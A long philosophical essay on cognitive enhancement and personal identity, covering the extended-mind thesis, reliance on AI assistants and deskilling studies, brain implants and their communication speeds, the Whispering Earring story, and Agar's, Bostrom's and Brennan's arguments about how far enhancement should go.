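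In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) distinguish enhancement in the full sense, which changes how a person's own mind or body works, from the broader category of intellectual augmentation. Augmentation includes anything that improves someone's decisions or mental performance, even if her mind works no better than before. A calculator is augmentation only in this broader sense, because it gives us the right answer to a long multiplication without our doing any mathematics. They suspect the same will be true of most AI available in the near future.

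### Otto's notebook

This way of sorting the cases assumes that we know where the teacher's mind stops. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, deny that it stops at the skull. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in one's head and about 300 on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If an implant turned the shapes equally fast, we would count its work as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

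Their best-known example is about belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries, and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called the address to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They list four features that make his case a clear one:

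- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted it at some time in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

They are unsure whether the last is necessary, since people may also pick up beliefs without noticing.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto's notebook is part of Otto himself, and tampering with it may be as wrong as tampering with his brain. Other people can also be part of someone's mind. The wife of the basketball coach John Wooden remembered names for him at crowded tournaments. If the teacher's husband does the same for her at parties, a perfect memory would replace a small part of her mind that is currently in him.

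Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think the view confuses what affects a mind with what is part of it. In their joke, someone asks why a pencil thinks that two and two make four, and Clark has to answer that it was connected to a mathematician. Clark replies that nobody claims the pencil thinks on its own, and that a single neuron doesn't think on its own either. Another worry is that the view would make the whole internet part of a person's mind, but the four conditions exclude most of it.

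Daniel Weiskopf's objection from 2008 seems more serious. If Inga learns that the museum has moved, she will also stop expecting to pass her favourite café on the way. Otto has to find and correct every entry in his notebook that the news affects, and he will keep acting on the old ones until he does. His notes are much less closely connected with one another than her memories are. An electronic notebook could narrow this gap by updating itself, but its entries would then include conclusions that Otto had never considered.

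Müller has argued elsewhere that the dispute is only about how to use the word "mental". He may be right, but the dispute also has a practical side. Stealing Otto's notebook does far more harm than stealing a guidebook, whether or not we call the notebook mental.

### When the notebook reasons

An AI assistant meets some of Otto's conditions better than a notebook does. The teacher can keep it with her all day and question it in ordinary language. But it clearly fails the requirement of past acceptance, because most of what it tells her is new to her.

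Under the condition of automatic acceptance, the assistant counts as an outside adviser if the teacher checks everything it tells her, and comes closer to being part of her mind if she stops checking. Otto can reasonably trust his notebook because he wrote it, but someone who trusts an assistant in the same way is being careless. The teacher therefore shouldn't aim to meet these conditions, even if doing so makes the assistant more "hers".

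Some uses of AI fall between thinking for oneself and consulting something else. When a program finishes a teacher's sentence and she keeps the ending, she didn't quite intend those words beforehand, but she didn't simply copy them either. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, call such hybrid work "midtended" because it falls between intended and extended. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark says that it is our basic nature to build thinking systems that are partly non-biological.

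In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) think designers should treat AI as a component of its user's own mind, because it now influences what people notice, which options they consider and how they describe themselves. Some of this influence occurs before conscious thought begins, as when a recommendation system selects what someone will see. They borrow the name "System 0" for this early influence, by analogy with psychologists' fast System 1 and slow System 2. They think an AI's safety depends on how the person and the machine work together, and that the main danger is "unstructured delegation", in which people hand over their judgement without deciding which parts to keep.

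The warning is sensible, but influence is a weak reason for calling something part of a person, because advertisers and relatives also affect what we notice and want. Gutoreva and colleagues concede that nobody has directly validated their framework and that System 0 is still a theoretical proposal.

They have a stronger case about source monitoring, the ability to remember whether we saw something, heard it from somebody or worked it out. Clark and Chalmers quote a character in Maureen McHugh's novel *China Mountain Zhang* who can query a computer with his thoughts and asks, "how do I know what is system and what is Zhang?" If "don't sign" occurs to the teacher in the same way as her own ideas do, she can't give it the extra scrutiny she would give to a stranger's advice, and she may also overrate her own intelligence.

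### The Whispering Earring

The blogger Scott Alexander's *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012) tells the story of a magical earring that gives advice. When someone first puts it on, it says, "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, it never repeats the suggestion. It then advises her on her decisions and is always right. Its advice may not be the best possible, but it is better than anything she would have thought of, and it aims only at making her happy. If she would be happiest doing her job badly and going home to bed, it tells her to do that.

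At first the earring gives advice only on major decisions. As it gets to know the wearer, it also tells her when to sleep and what to have for breakfast. Eventually it switches to a language of hisses and clicks that stand for individual muscle movements, and she learns to follow them by reflex. Wearers usually end up rich and much loved, with large, happy families, and none of the 274 on record ever regretted taking its advice. But the priests who prepare their bodies for burial find that the neocortex, the part of the brain we mostly reason with, has wasted away, while the parts that handle reflexes have grown. A visiting sage questions the earring for two hours, takes it off and recommends that the city lock it in its deepest vault.

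If the teacher wore the earring, her husband would recognise her easily. She would be as affectionate as ever, and perhaps more patient with his mother. She would run her life better than anyone she knew, though there would be less and less intelligence in her own head. Of the four questions about whether she was still "the same", we could clearly answer yes to the one about recognition, but that would tell us very little about the other three.

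*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of “The Whispering Earring”*, an essay from 2026, argues that the earring may have preserved its wearer, though most readers think it destroyed her. If she still leads a coherent life with most of her neocortex gone, only the earring could be doing what her neocortex did, so it must contain a very detailed model of her. The essay compares this to a computer that reproduces an abacus perfectly, which it counts as a real abacus. On this reading, her mind has slowly moved into better hardware, and the opening warning is a kind of informed consent for people who believe that they are their brains.

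The essay is right that the answer depends on one's theory of personal identity. The teacher may survive in the earring if psychological continuity is enough for survival, but not if she is an animal or a brain. But the comparison with the abacus doesn't fit the story. The computer is an abacus because it always gives the same result as the original, whereas the earring always gives a better answer than the wearer would have reached. It has to predict her to do that, but predicting someone isn't the same as being her. Her husband can often guess what she will order in a restaurant, and could suggest something she would like more, without any of her thinking happening in him.

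When a reader of the story asked why it should matter who is living such a successful life, Alexander asked whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, took over her goals and then lived much the same life, only better. Another reader pointed out that some goals include doing the thinking oneself. Someone who wants to solve a sudoku doesn't want to be told the answer. The teacher may feel the same about choosing her sister's birthday present. Her sister would prefer the earring's choice, but might like it less once she found out that the earring had chosen it.

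One reader thought the wasted brain made the earring too obviously sinister, and proposed a harder case. "Consequence glasses" would make salad taste wonderful, give bad business partners an untrustworthy look, and make suitable romantic partners seem more beautiful than anyone else. The wearer would make every choice herself, without being told what to do, and could turn the effect up or down. At a low setting this seems close to having good instincts, but at the highest setting the designer's judgment would largely replace her own.

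### What implants can do in 2026

On 28 January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, an American paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Vance, in *The Merge*, describes how a surgeon removed a circle of bone from Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. He can now move a cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go. The software translates his intended movements into commands, but he still has to think of the moves when he uses it to play chess, so Vance overstates the case when he writes of AI "fused right into his brain".

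Neuralink had 21 participants by the end of January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). In November the company said it had worked with more than 30, and that the American regulator had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study meant to support an application to sell the device. The implant is still experimental and doesn't restore movement, sensation or natural speech, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

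The clearest progress is in communication. Some of Neuralink's participants have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives the company's target as 140, roughly the speed of conversation. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 22 words a minute from another typing implant, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words. Implants that decode attempts to speak have been faster. One woman reached 62 words a minute, according to Stanford University's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*. The Executive Brief's *UC Davis proves an ALS brain implant can speak with 99% accuracy* reports that a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis has used another at home for more than 3,800 hours, at 56 words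 a minute. These numbers come from very few people, and some are best performances rather than averages, but they are a large gain for someone who could barely communicate before.

Merge Labs has a more ambitious aim but has shown much less. The company, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised $252 million in January 2026 to connect people seamlessly with AI, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). OpenAI was the largest investor, according to Gülen's *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round* (2026). Merge told Core Memory, in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, that it would start by using ultrasound to detect neurons' activity, along with proteins that strengthen their signals. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Merge's staff as wanting to "avoid implants into brain tissue". BCI Intel's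 *Merge Ultrasound BCI* listed no published results in people as of May 2026.

No implant is known to have raised anyone's general intelligence. Communication implants read brain signals and were never meant to improve thinking. A few experiments have come closer by stimulating the brain to improve memory. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) detected when epilepsy patients were about to fail to store a word, stimulated part of the temporal lobe at those moments, and improved recall by about 15 per cent. Hampson and colleagues (2018) stimulated the hippocampus with patterns based on each patient's own activity and reported gains of around 35 per cent on picture-memory tasks. These devices do improve how the brain itself works. But the patients already had electrodes because of their epilepsy, many had poor memories, and remembering more words doesn't improve a person's ability at reasoning tasks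 such as algebra.

### Ten bits a second

Musk has often complained that people get information out of their heads far too slowly, and he hopes implants will speed this up. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that implants would help much. It estimates that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

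Typing gives an estimate of how fast a person can produce information. A skilled typist manages 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so she produces about 10 bits a second. Memorising a Rubik's cube to solve it blindfold gives a similar rate. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits. A record-holder memorised one in about five and a half seconds, or 12 bits a second. The senses take in something like a billion bits a second, and it is unclear why we discard nearly all of it.

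The same method puts the implants on a common scale. We assume five characters per word and one bit per character, so we multiply words per minute by five and divide by 60 to get bits per second.

| | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Brown University's typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink's typing implant | 40 | 3.3 |
| The implant used at home for 3,800 hours | 56 | 4.7 |
| Stanford's speech implant | 62 | 5.2 |
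| A skilled typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target | 140 | 11.7 |

Companies often quote bits a second for a different task, choosing targets with a cursor. Picking the right square out of 1,024 once a second would give 10 bits a second, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Tesla Mag says that an ordinary mouse user reaches 8 to 10 bits a second and that one Neuralink participant passed 10 in his first week. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* claims more than 200, but that figure is the company's benchmark of its device, not the speed at which a patient has communicated.

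If thinking, rather than speech or movement, limits how fast we communicate, an implant can bring a paralysed person up to the speed of everybody else but won't take an able-bodied person far beyond it. Zheng and Meister remark that Musk might as well use a telephone instead of an implant. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who study movement, replied in 2025 that the brain as a whole processes far more than 10 bits per second, for instance to keep us upright on uneven ground. That is true, but we mostly don't notice this kind of control, and no one hopes to use it to converse with an AI.

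The estimate doesn't rule out a great increase in intelligence. An implant that improved the processing behind the 10 bits could make each choice much better without the teacher making more of them. A good chess move, for example, takes no more bits to announce than a bad one. For the same reason, a machine that reasons for her doesn't need a fast connection, since "don't sign" is only a few bits long. A faster channel would matter most if the machine sent her more conclusions than she could consider, but then she would either ignore most of them or follow them without thinking, like someone wearing the earring.

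### Losing skills to a machine

People may also lose skills by using ordinary software, without any implant. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

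That is a fall of about a fifth, which would matter a great deal to the patients. But the study wasn't randomised. The doctors were also busier in the later period, and the patients they examined without AI may have differed from the earlier ones. The study is therefore good evidence of a decline, but weaker evidence that reliance on AI caused it.

Randomised experiments have tested learners instead of experts. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that everyone took without help. Other pupils used a version that held back the answer and gave hints written with teachers' help. They did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as pupils who had practised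 without a chatbot.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar among 52 programmers, most of them junior, who were learning an unfamiliar set of tools. Those who could use an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent in a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who couldn't. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code.

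*Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, the plan for another experiment, notes that people had the same worry about calculators and search engines. Most of us can no longer do long division easily and don't miss it. Gutoreva and colleagues rightly point out that people have always moved their effort elsewhere when a tool took over part of their work. But they think AI is different because it also explains and evaluates, which people need to be able to do themselves to tell whether a tool has gone wrong. For example, a doctor who has forgotten how to find adenomas can't notice when the software misses one.

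The teacher's character could suffer as well as her skills. If an assistant wrote all her messages to her sister, the messages would be kinder, but the teacher would get less practice at noticing when her sister was upset. None of these studies measured this kind of effect. They lasted hours or months, and it would probably take years for someone to become less attentive to people she loves.

### The case for merging, and the biological alternative

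Altman argued in a 2017 blog post that a merger of people with machines had already begun, because phones and social media were shaping what people did and felt. He thought humans and AI would come into conflict if they were separate species that both wanted to be in charge, so it would be better to form a single team. He said the merger could involve electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. Erler and Müller report that Musk thinks AI will make people obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it, but they add that it is much less clear how this would work. Bloomberg says investors expect that people may feel compelled to take part.

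People who argue for merging with machines assume that a person connected to a very intelligent one would share in its success. She would do so only if she contributed something. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone. Chess programs are now so good that a grandmaster who overrules one usually chooses a worse move. If the same happened in business or war, merged people who insisted on thinking matters over would lose to those who let the machine decide, and merging would not really have kept a person from becoming obsolete.

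Connecting a person to a machine also doesn't ensure that its goals match hers. Erler and Müller warn that a manufacturer could design an adviser to steer people towards its own products, and that criminals might hijack an implant. An AI with harmful goals would be more dangerous with direct access to her brain than on a separate computer. She might also not survive the process, as Schneider warned.

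Yudkowsky would instead like biologists to make some people far more intelligent, so that they could work out how to build superhuman AI safely. Meanwhile, he wants governments to stop the development of such AI, because he thinks that if it were built with anything like present methods it would probably kill everyone. The advantage of starting with people is that they already have human values. A surgeon or geneticist only has to avoid damaging those values, whereas programmers would have to give them to a machine, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

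The word "only" may be too hopeful, given Yudkowsky's own warnings about enlarging one part of a brain. A highly augmented person could also keep every human value and still be dangerous, because those values include ambition and loyalty to one's own side, and most of history's tyrants had ordinary human brains.

Increasing intelligence biologically is slow. Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that choosing the embryo with the most favourable genes out of ten would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Better genetic predictions would raise that number, but a child conceived in 2027 won't be 20 until 2047. Nobody has yet used gene editing to make an adult more intelligent, whereas adults can already use AI assistants.

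There is better evidence, though, that the biological route would preserve character. It would probably first produce people as clever as the cleverest now alive, who have much the same range of personalities as everyone else. We have no comparable evidence about the effects of years of close connection with a reasoning machine. But the teacher can stop using an assistant, while she can't reverse a change to her genes. An external tool used with some care seems to me the safest choice for her as a person, but a poor way to make her more intelligent. An implant that took over her reasoning would have the disadvantages of both, because it would be hard to remove and wouldn't improve her own mind.

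### Keeping her own judgement at work

How much of her own thinking the teacher still does depends partly on what the machine gives her. Bastani's pupils learned less when the chatbot gave them answers, but mostly avoided this when it gave them hints. Erler and Müller describe a similar choice between advisers on moral questions. One proposed adviser would take a person's stated values and work out what they imply. Another, proposed by Lara and Deckers, would question the person as Socrates did, until they had thought the problem through. If the teacher were wondering whether to lend her sister money again, the Socratic adviser might ask what she would do if the money never came back. She would still have to decide, and would probably understand her decision better.

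A simpler safeguard is to have her decide before she sees the machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people were less likely to accept a computer's bad advice if they had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that wants satisfied customers has a reason to leave such features out.

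Gutoreva and colleagues want assistants to show where their claims come from, say how uncertain they are, make sources easy to compare and tell people to check when the stakes are high. These features help people who do check. But the researchers also warn that a fluent explanation can leave people feeling that they understand, so people need to be able to test the explanation. For example, a page reference to a ruinous clause in a lease is more useful than three persuasive paragraphs about it, because the person can read the clause for themselves.

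She also needs practice without the machine. One of Alexander's readers said he would wear the earring for a day or two a week, and take it off for a month if it ever told him to do something he saw no plausible reason for. Similarly, a hospital could have its doctors do some examinations unaided and track what they find.

Gutoreva and colleagues suggest testing whether a person still uses her own judgement by measuring how far her conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions. This could mislead, because someone with an excellent adviser should agree with it most of the time. A more informative test would be to insert an occasional deliberate mistake into the AI's suggestions and see whether she catches it. Airport managers do something similar when they add images of weapons to the X-rays of harmless bags.

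All of these methods assume that she can follow the machine's reasons if she tries. That assumption holds when the subject is a lease. But if the machine's intelligence were as far above hers as hers is above an ant's, she could not tell its good reasons from its bad ones, however long she questioned it. She would have to take its advice on trust, do without it, or try to raise her own intelligence until she could follow its reasons.

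## Whether there is a point at which to stop

If the teacher raises her own intelligence instead of taking a machine's advice on trust, she has to decide how far to go. Transhumanists such as Kurzweil see no reason to stop at any particular level. Agar thinks she should stop at or a little beyond the best humans can do now, and he has written two books against going further.

### Agar's argument

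Agar's main argument is about prudence, meaning what is good for the person who undergoes the change. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many of the experiences and achievements that matter most to us are valuable only relative to human capacities.
2. Radical enhancement would put them out of a person's reach or make them dull to her.
3. In deciding whether to go ahead, she should judge by the values she has now.
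4. So nearly everyone has good reason to refuse radical enhancement.

In his letter to Danaher, Agar says that we care about Jane Austen's fiction because of what we learn from it about human beings. He doesn't claim that every possible mind ought to enjoy it, and he says there is nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee. But given what he values, becoming either would be a mistake for him. Moderate enhancement is acceptable because people could still enjoy the things he values, as a teacher with a mnemonist's memory could still find *Emma* funny.

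Danaher explains the theory behind this in *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014). Agar borrows a distinction from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who pointed out that chess offers two kinds of reward. Prize money is an external good, which a player could get in other ways. The experience of planning an attack or working out an endgame is an internal good, because it comes only from playing.

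If we count only external goods, more ability always seems better, a view Agar calls the objective ideal of enhancement. On this view, a second 400 extra years of life may add less than the first, but more ability never makes a life worse. On his anthropocentric ideal, which also counts internal goods, value can rise with enhancement and then fall. An extra 100 IQ points might improve the teacher's life, while an extra 500, if such a score were possible, might make it worse. Agar thinks both ideals are legitimate, and he doesn't claim that enhancing every ability eventually makes life worse. More resistance to infection might always be better, since hardly anyone values being ill.

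Danaher doubts that the distinction supports the fall in value. Someone who thinks more ability is always better can care about internal goods too, and expect a cleverer person to get more of them. Greater ability can make one activity less rewarding without making a whole life less rewarding. If the teacher could see the best move in any position at a glance, chess would be as dull to her as noughts and crosses. But adults who have outgrown noughts and crosses aren't worse off, because they have found better games. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews similarly argues that descendants brilliant enough to be bored by our scientific problems could find harder ones. Bostrom adds that people who learn to appreciate Schoenberg can still delight in folk songs.

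Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, sides with Agar on whether old pleasures would last. She notes that we have some things in common with chimpanzees, but few of us take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair. The comparison is not quite fair, because no human was once a chimpanzee who enjoyed grooming and then lost the taste for it. The teacher, by contrast, would start with her pleasures and might keep some of them.

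A radically enhanced person could replace easy problems with harder ones, but she couldn't replace her sister with a new friend in the same way. The premise that radical enhancement would make human goods dull is therefore most worrying for her attachments. Whether it holds for them depends on whether her values would change, which nobody can predict with confidence.

### Marathons and chess

Agar also tries to show that we already care less about superhuman achievements than human ones. *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), another of Danaher's articles, describes his two examples. In 2008 Haile Gebrselassie ran the Berlin marathon in 2 hours, 3 minutes and 59 seconds, and people began to argue about whether anyone would ever run one in under two hours. Agar compares him with a runner whose blood contains "respirocytes", microscopic robots that Robert Freitas has proposed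 as a replacement for haemoglobin. She could sprint for 15 minutes or more, and it might take a 262-mile race to test her. Agar expects that race to excite us less. His second example is chess, which computers play far better than people do, although most fans would rather watch people play.

His explanation is that we engage with a performance when we can imagine, more or less accurately, what it is like to give it. An ordinary club player can read Kasparov's notes and follow his plans, partly because Kasparov was once a weak player himself, but nobody can imagine examining 200 million positions a second, as Deep Blue did.

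Danaher has two objections. First, Agar explains why some feats don't interest us, but that doesn't show that we would be right to think them less valuable. Second, some superhuman feats aren't hard to imagine. Danaher can imagine sprinting and running for a long time, so he sees no great difficulty in imagining the two combined. He does agree with Agar about chess computers.

Even the chess example is weaker than it was. In 2017 DeepMind published games by its program AlphaZero, and grandmasters studied them with delight because of its bold sacrifices. They enjoyed the moves, much as people enjoy watching cheetahs run, even though they couldn't imagine how the program had found them.

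What interests a spectator is a poor guide to what would be good for the person taking part. A six-year-old who finds her parents' dinner parties boring may love giving her own thirty years later. Agar accepts that superhuman people might find their new abilities thrilling, so his argument depends heavily on the premise that the teacher should judge by the values she has now.

### Is the argument circular?

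Some critics think this premise begs the question. Falao (2016), in *From Humanity to Posthumanity*, objects that being human doesn't oblige anyone to stay human, and that we have no clear definition of "human".

The charge has some force against Agar's earlier book, *Humanity's End* (2010), which relies on the idea that different species properly value different things. In *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), Danaher reconstructs Agar's reasoning as follows. Members of one species may rightly value experiences that have no value for members of another. Radical enhancement may create beings who aren't members of our species and whose lives would lack value by our standards, so he concludes that we shouldn't pursue it. Danaher replies that Agar has to show why the boundary between species matters so much. If posthuman lives are valuable from a posthuman point of view, someone could ask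 why we shouldn't adopt that point of view.

The teacher's case adds to the difficulty. If species membership depends on descent, she is still *Homo sapiens* at the far level, so an argument about leaving the species doesn't apply to her.

Danaher also questions Agar's use of the precautionary principle, the idea that we should avoid an activity that might have a very bad outcome even if that outcome is unlikely. Neil Manson has shown that this is only a template, which has to be completed by specifying what damage counts, how strong the evidence linking the activity to the damage must be, and what we should do about it. If these are specified loosely enough, the principle would also forbid the teacher to *refuse* enhancement, because an unenhanced person might fail to find a cure that a cleverer one would have found.

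Agar's later argument rests only on the claim that a person has certain values and would lose what she values through radical enhancement. It isn't circular, and it doesn't depend on claims about species or on precaution. If the teacher cares most about her marriage and her relationship with her sister, and radical enhancement would probably end the closeness in both, she has a good reason to refuse, even if she doesn't believe that human beings have a duty to remain human.

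But this version no longer applies to everyone. Bostrom imagines a Mr Bloggs who is so committed to his wife that he would never go against her central wishes, one of which is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman might be bad for this man. He thinks most people don't have such commitments, because they could keep their promises and finish their projects as well or better with greater abilities. Agar thinks radical enhancement would be irrational for the vast majority of us. So the two philosophers disagree less about principle than about what most people value and whether those things would survive enhancement.

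### Cures, and pleasures nobody has had

A far-level scientist might cure cancer, and it would seem perverse to give that up so that people can go on enjoying chess. Agar answers that we don't have to choose, because machines can find cures while we stay as we are. He compares this to a pharaoh who wants to build a pyramid and could either pay for drugs and robotic limbs to make his workers stronger or buy machines that cut and lift stone. The machines are easier to build because they don't have to work inside a human body.

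*Should we bet on radical enhancement?* (Danaher, 2014) sets this out as a decision tree with four outcomes. We either enhance radically or don't, and either way we may or may not get the great external good, such as a cure. Radical enhancement loses the present internal goods in both of its outcomes, so moderate enhancement looks like the safer bet. Danaher points out that the tree leaves out any new internal goods that enhanced people might enjoy.

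We can add them with a little algebra. Let *E* be the value of the cure, *p* the chance of finding it through radical enhancement, and *q* the chance of finding it with machines. Let *H* be the human goods that radical enhancement would cost, and *N* the new goods it would bring. Radical enhancement is the better bet only if

*pE* + *N* > *qE* + *H*, which is the same as *N* − *H* > (*q* − *p*)*E*.

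If the two routes are equally likely to produce the cure, *E* drops out, and the choice depends only on whether the new goods would be better than the old. If Agar is right that machines are more likely to produce it, the new goods have to be better by enough to make up for the lower chance of a cure. With a cure worth 100, a 50 per cent chance by machine and a 40 per cent chance by enhancement, they have to be better by 10. Agar's reply about cures is therefore good, as long as people can keep such machines under control. But it doesn't establish how large *N* is, and Danaher asks whether it isn't better to stick with what we know.

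Bostrom argues that *N* could be very large by the standards people already have. People spend heavily on education, and they want to remember names, follow hard arguments and hear more in music. Those who already have a talent seem at least as keen to improve it as those who don't. He would expect the most musical people to practise at least as hard as others even if they all had to spend their lives in solitary confinement with books, paints and musical instruments, and had no chance of fame or money. A hundred dollars means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but extra ability doesn't seem to lose its appeal in the same way. Bostrom thinks it would be odd if that changed just above the present human maximum.

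His evidence is partly anecdotal, as he admits. He also notes that people may have become talented at an activity because they already cared about it, in which case their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what more ability would be worth to someone else. And even the best violinist alive has improved only within the human range, so such examples may not show what ability beyond that range would be worth.

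Still, people's stated reluctance to change is not very good evidence either. In one survey Bostrom cites, only 27 per cent said they would like to live to 100 or more. But when a later question asked whether living to 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress, 64 per cent said it would. Restrictions should not make a long life more appealing, so at least one of those answers was probably not well considered. People are also often bad at judging lives they haven't led. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic, while most people who have become paraplegic find their lives worth living.

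Bostrom compares us to a tribe that has always lived in one deep valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and a sea, and returns to say that such a large country probably contains something valuable. The range of possible posthuman lives is also much larger than the range of human ones, which is a good reason to expect some of them to be wonderful, though it probably also includes worse lives than any we know. The comparison is too favourable to enhancement in one respect, because the sage came home unchanged. A person can't experience posthuman life without becoming someone who may no longer want a human one. L. A. Paul discusses this difficulty in her work on choices that change the person making them.

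### Bias towards the way things are

Opponents of enhancement may prefer what they are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes checking for this by asking anyone who thinks it would be bad to make people more intelligent whether it would be good to make them less intelligent. Someone who objects to both changes is claiming that the present level is at least a local optimum, meaning that a change in either direction would make things worse. They need to give a reason for believing this, because human intelligence could have settled at a wide range of levels, very few of which can be optimal, and it would be surprising if evolution had left us at one of them.

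A second version of the test deals with the reply that any change is disruptive. Suppose a poison that can't be removed gets into the water supply and will slightly lower everybody's intelligence. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Most of us would take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and if we do nothing we will all become cleverer than we ever were. Hardly anyone would want to damage our brains to prevent this. If we don't mind becoming cleverer that way, it is hard to explain why we should object to becoming cleverer directly.

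According to Bostrom and Ord's summary, the case for cognitive enhancement is very strong if we remove status quo bias and judge by consequences. They don't claim that preferring the status quo is always a mistake. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal test*, they say that people can meet the test's challenge "in many cases". People might show, for instance, that the drawbacks or dangers of changing outweigh the benefit. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked another way to meet the challenge, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they believed.

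Agar can meet part of the challenge. A tailored suit fits its owner better than a larger or smaller one, and that isn't a coincidence, because the tailor measured him first. Our friendships, jokes and novels likewise developed around human abilities, so we should expect them to suit minds like ours better than much more or less capable minds.

This reply explains why human culture suits human minds, but not why the limit should be near the human *maximum*. The teacher's marriage and friendships grew up around her abilities, not Einstein's, so they would suit her best near her present level of intelligence. Yet Agar has no objection to her becoming as clever as Einstein. If her relationships can survive that change, we need a reason to think they couldn't survive a larger one. The point at which her losses begin to exceed her gains might depend less on the top of the human range, which is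 partly an accident of who has been born, than on how well her family and friends can keep up with her.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended keeping what we have on different grounds. He thought we have reason to preserve a valuable thing because it exists and is valuable, even if we could replace it with something better. People feel this about old buildings and, much more strongly, about people they love. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* (Davies 2016) compares Cohen's view with Agar's. The teacher can admit that a posthuman life would be better and still reasonably prefer her own, so her preference isn't a bias in Bostrom and Ord's sense.

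However, a wish to preserve what we value can also be a reason to enhance our brains. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* notes that some enhancements respect existing value and that others may be necessary to preserve it. A treatment that kept the teacher's memory sharp at 90 might help preserve her marriage. Davies also doubts that people's values would change as drastically as Agar predicts, though he finds Agar's argument more plausible for increased intelligence than for longer life.

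### Going slowly

If the danger is sudden change, people might avoid it by changing gradually. In an interview with The Creative Process, Bostrom says that someone with a bad knee would probably want a better one, and that perfect eyesight is attractive too, but that a person who goes on improving everything may eventually not be clearly human. He says that becoming some kind of idealised being may be a desirable destiny for humanity, but "I'm not sure we would want to rush there immediately."

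Brennan has the most detailed plan for a stopping point. He proposes spreading moderate steps over generations, with long pauses between them so that scientists could look for unexpected harm. Everyone would have a say before each new step, and society could withdraw at any time. If the next step were unavoidably radical, Brennan says we should not take it.

Brennan allows one exception. Someone who had refused enhancement, as the Amish refuse much modern technology, might later want to catch up with everybody else. Brennan would let her do so after a full medical and psychological assessment, like those that some countries require before voluntary euthanasia. He describes such a person as choosing to "psychologically euthanise" herself. This alarming comparison shows how seriously he takes Agar's warnings about sudden change.

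Brennan also admits that, even if the plan works perfectly, people many generations from now might regard us much as we regard *Homo erectus*, with scientific curiosity and little fellow feeling. He replies that humanity would have chosen these changes to improve itself, and could have stopped at any stage.

That reassurance is weaker than it sounds, because the people who vote on the tenth step will have been through nine, and those steps may have changed what they want. They could approve the tenth unanimously even if it would have horrified the first generation. It isn't obvious that we should mind this. A devout farmer in 1600 might have been horrified by much of modern life, but few people think he should have had a veto over it. Our descendants will be other people, with a claim to live by their own values. The teacher's situation is different because the woman who reaches the last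 step may be the same woman who took the first, and she will have given up her own marriage.

### Gandhi and the murder pills

Scott Alexander describes this problem with a story in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to murder people, because he doesn't want anyone to be murdered. But he would accept a million dollars to take a pill that made him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder, because he would still be very peaceful and could save lives by giving the money to charity.

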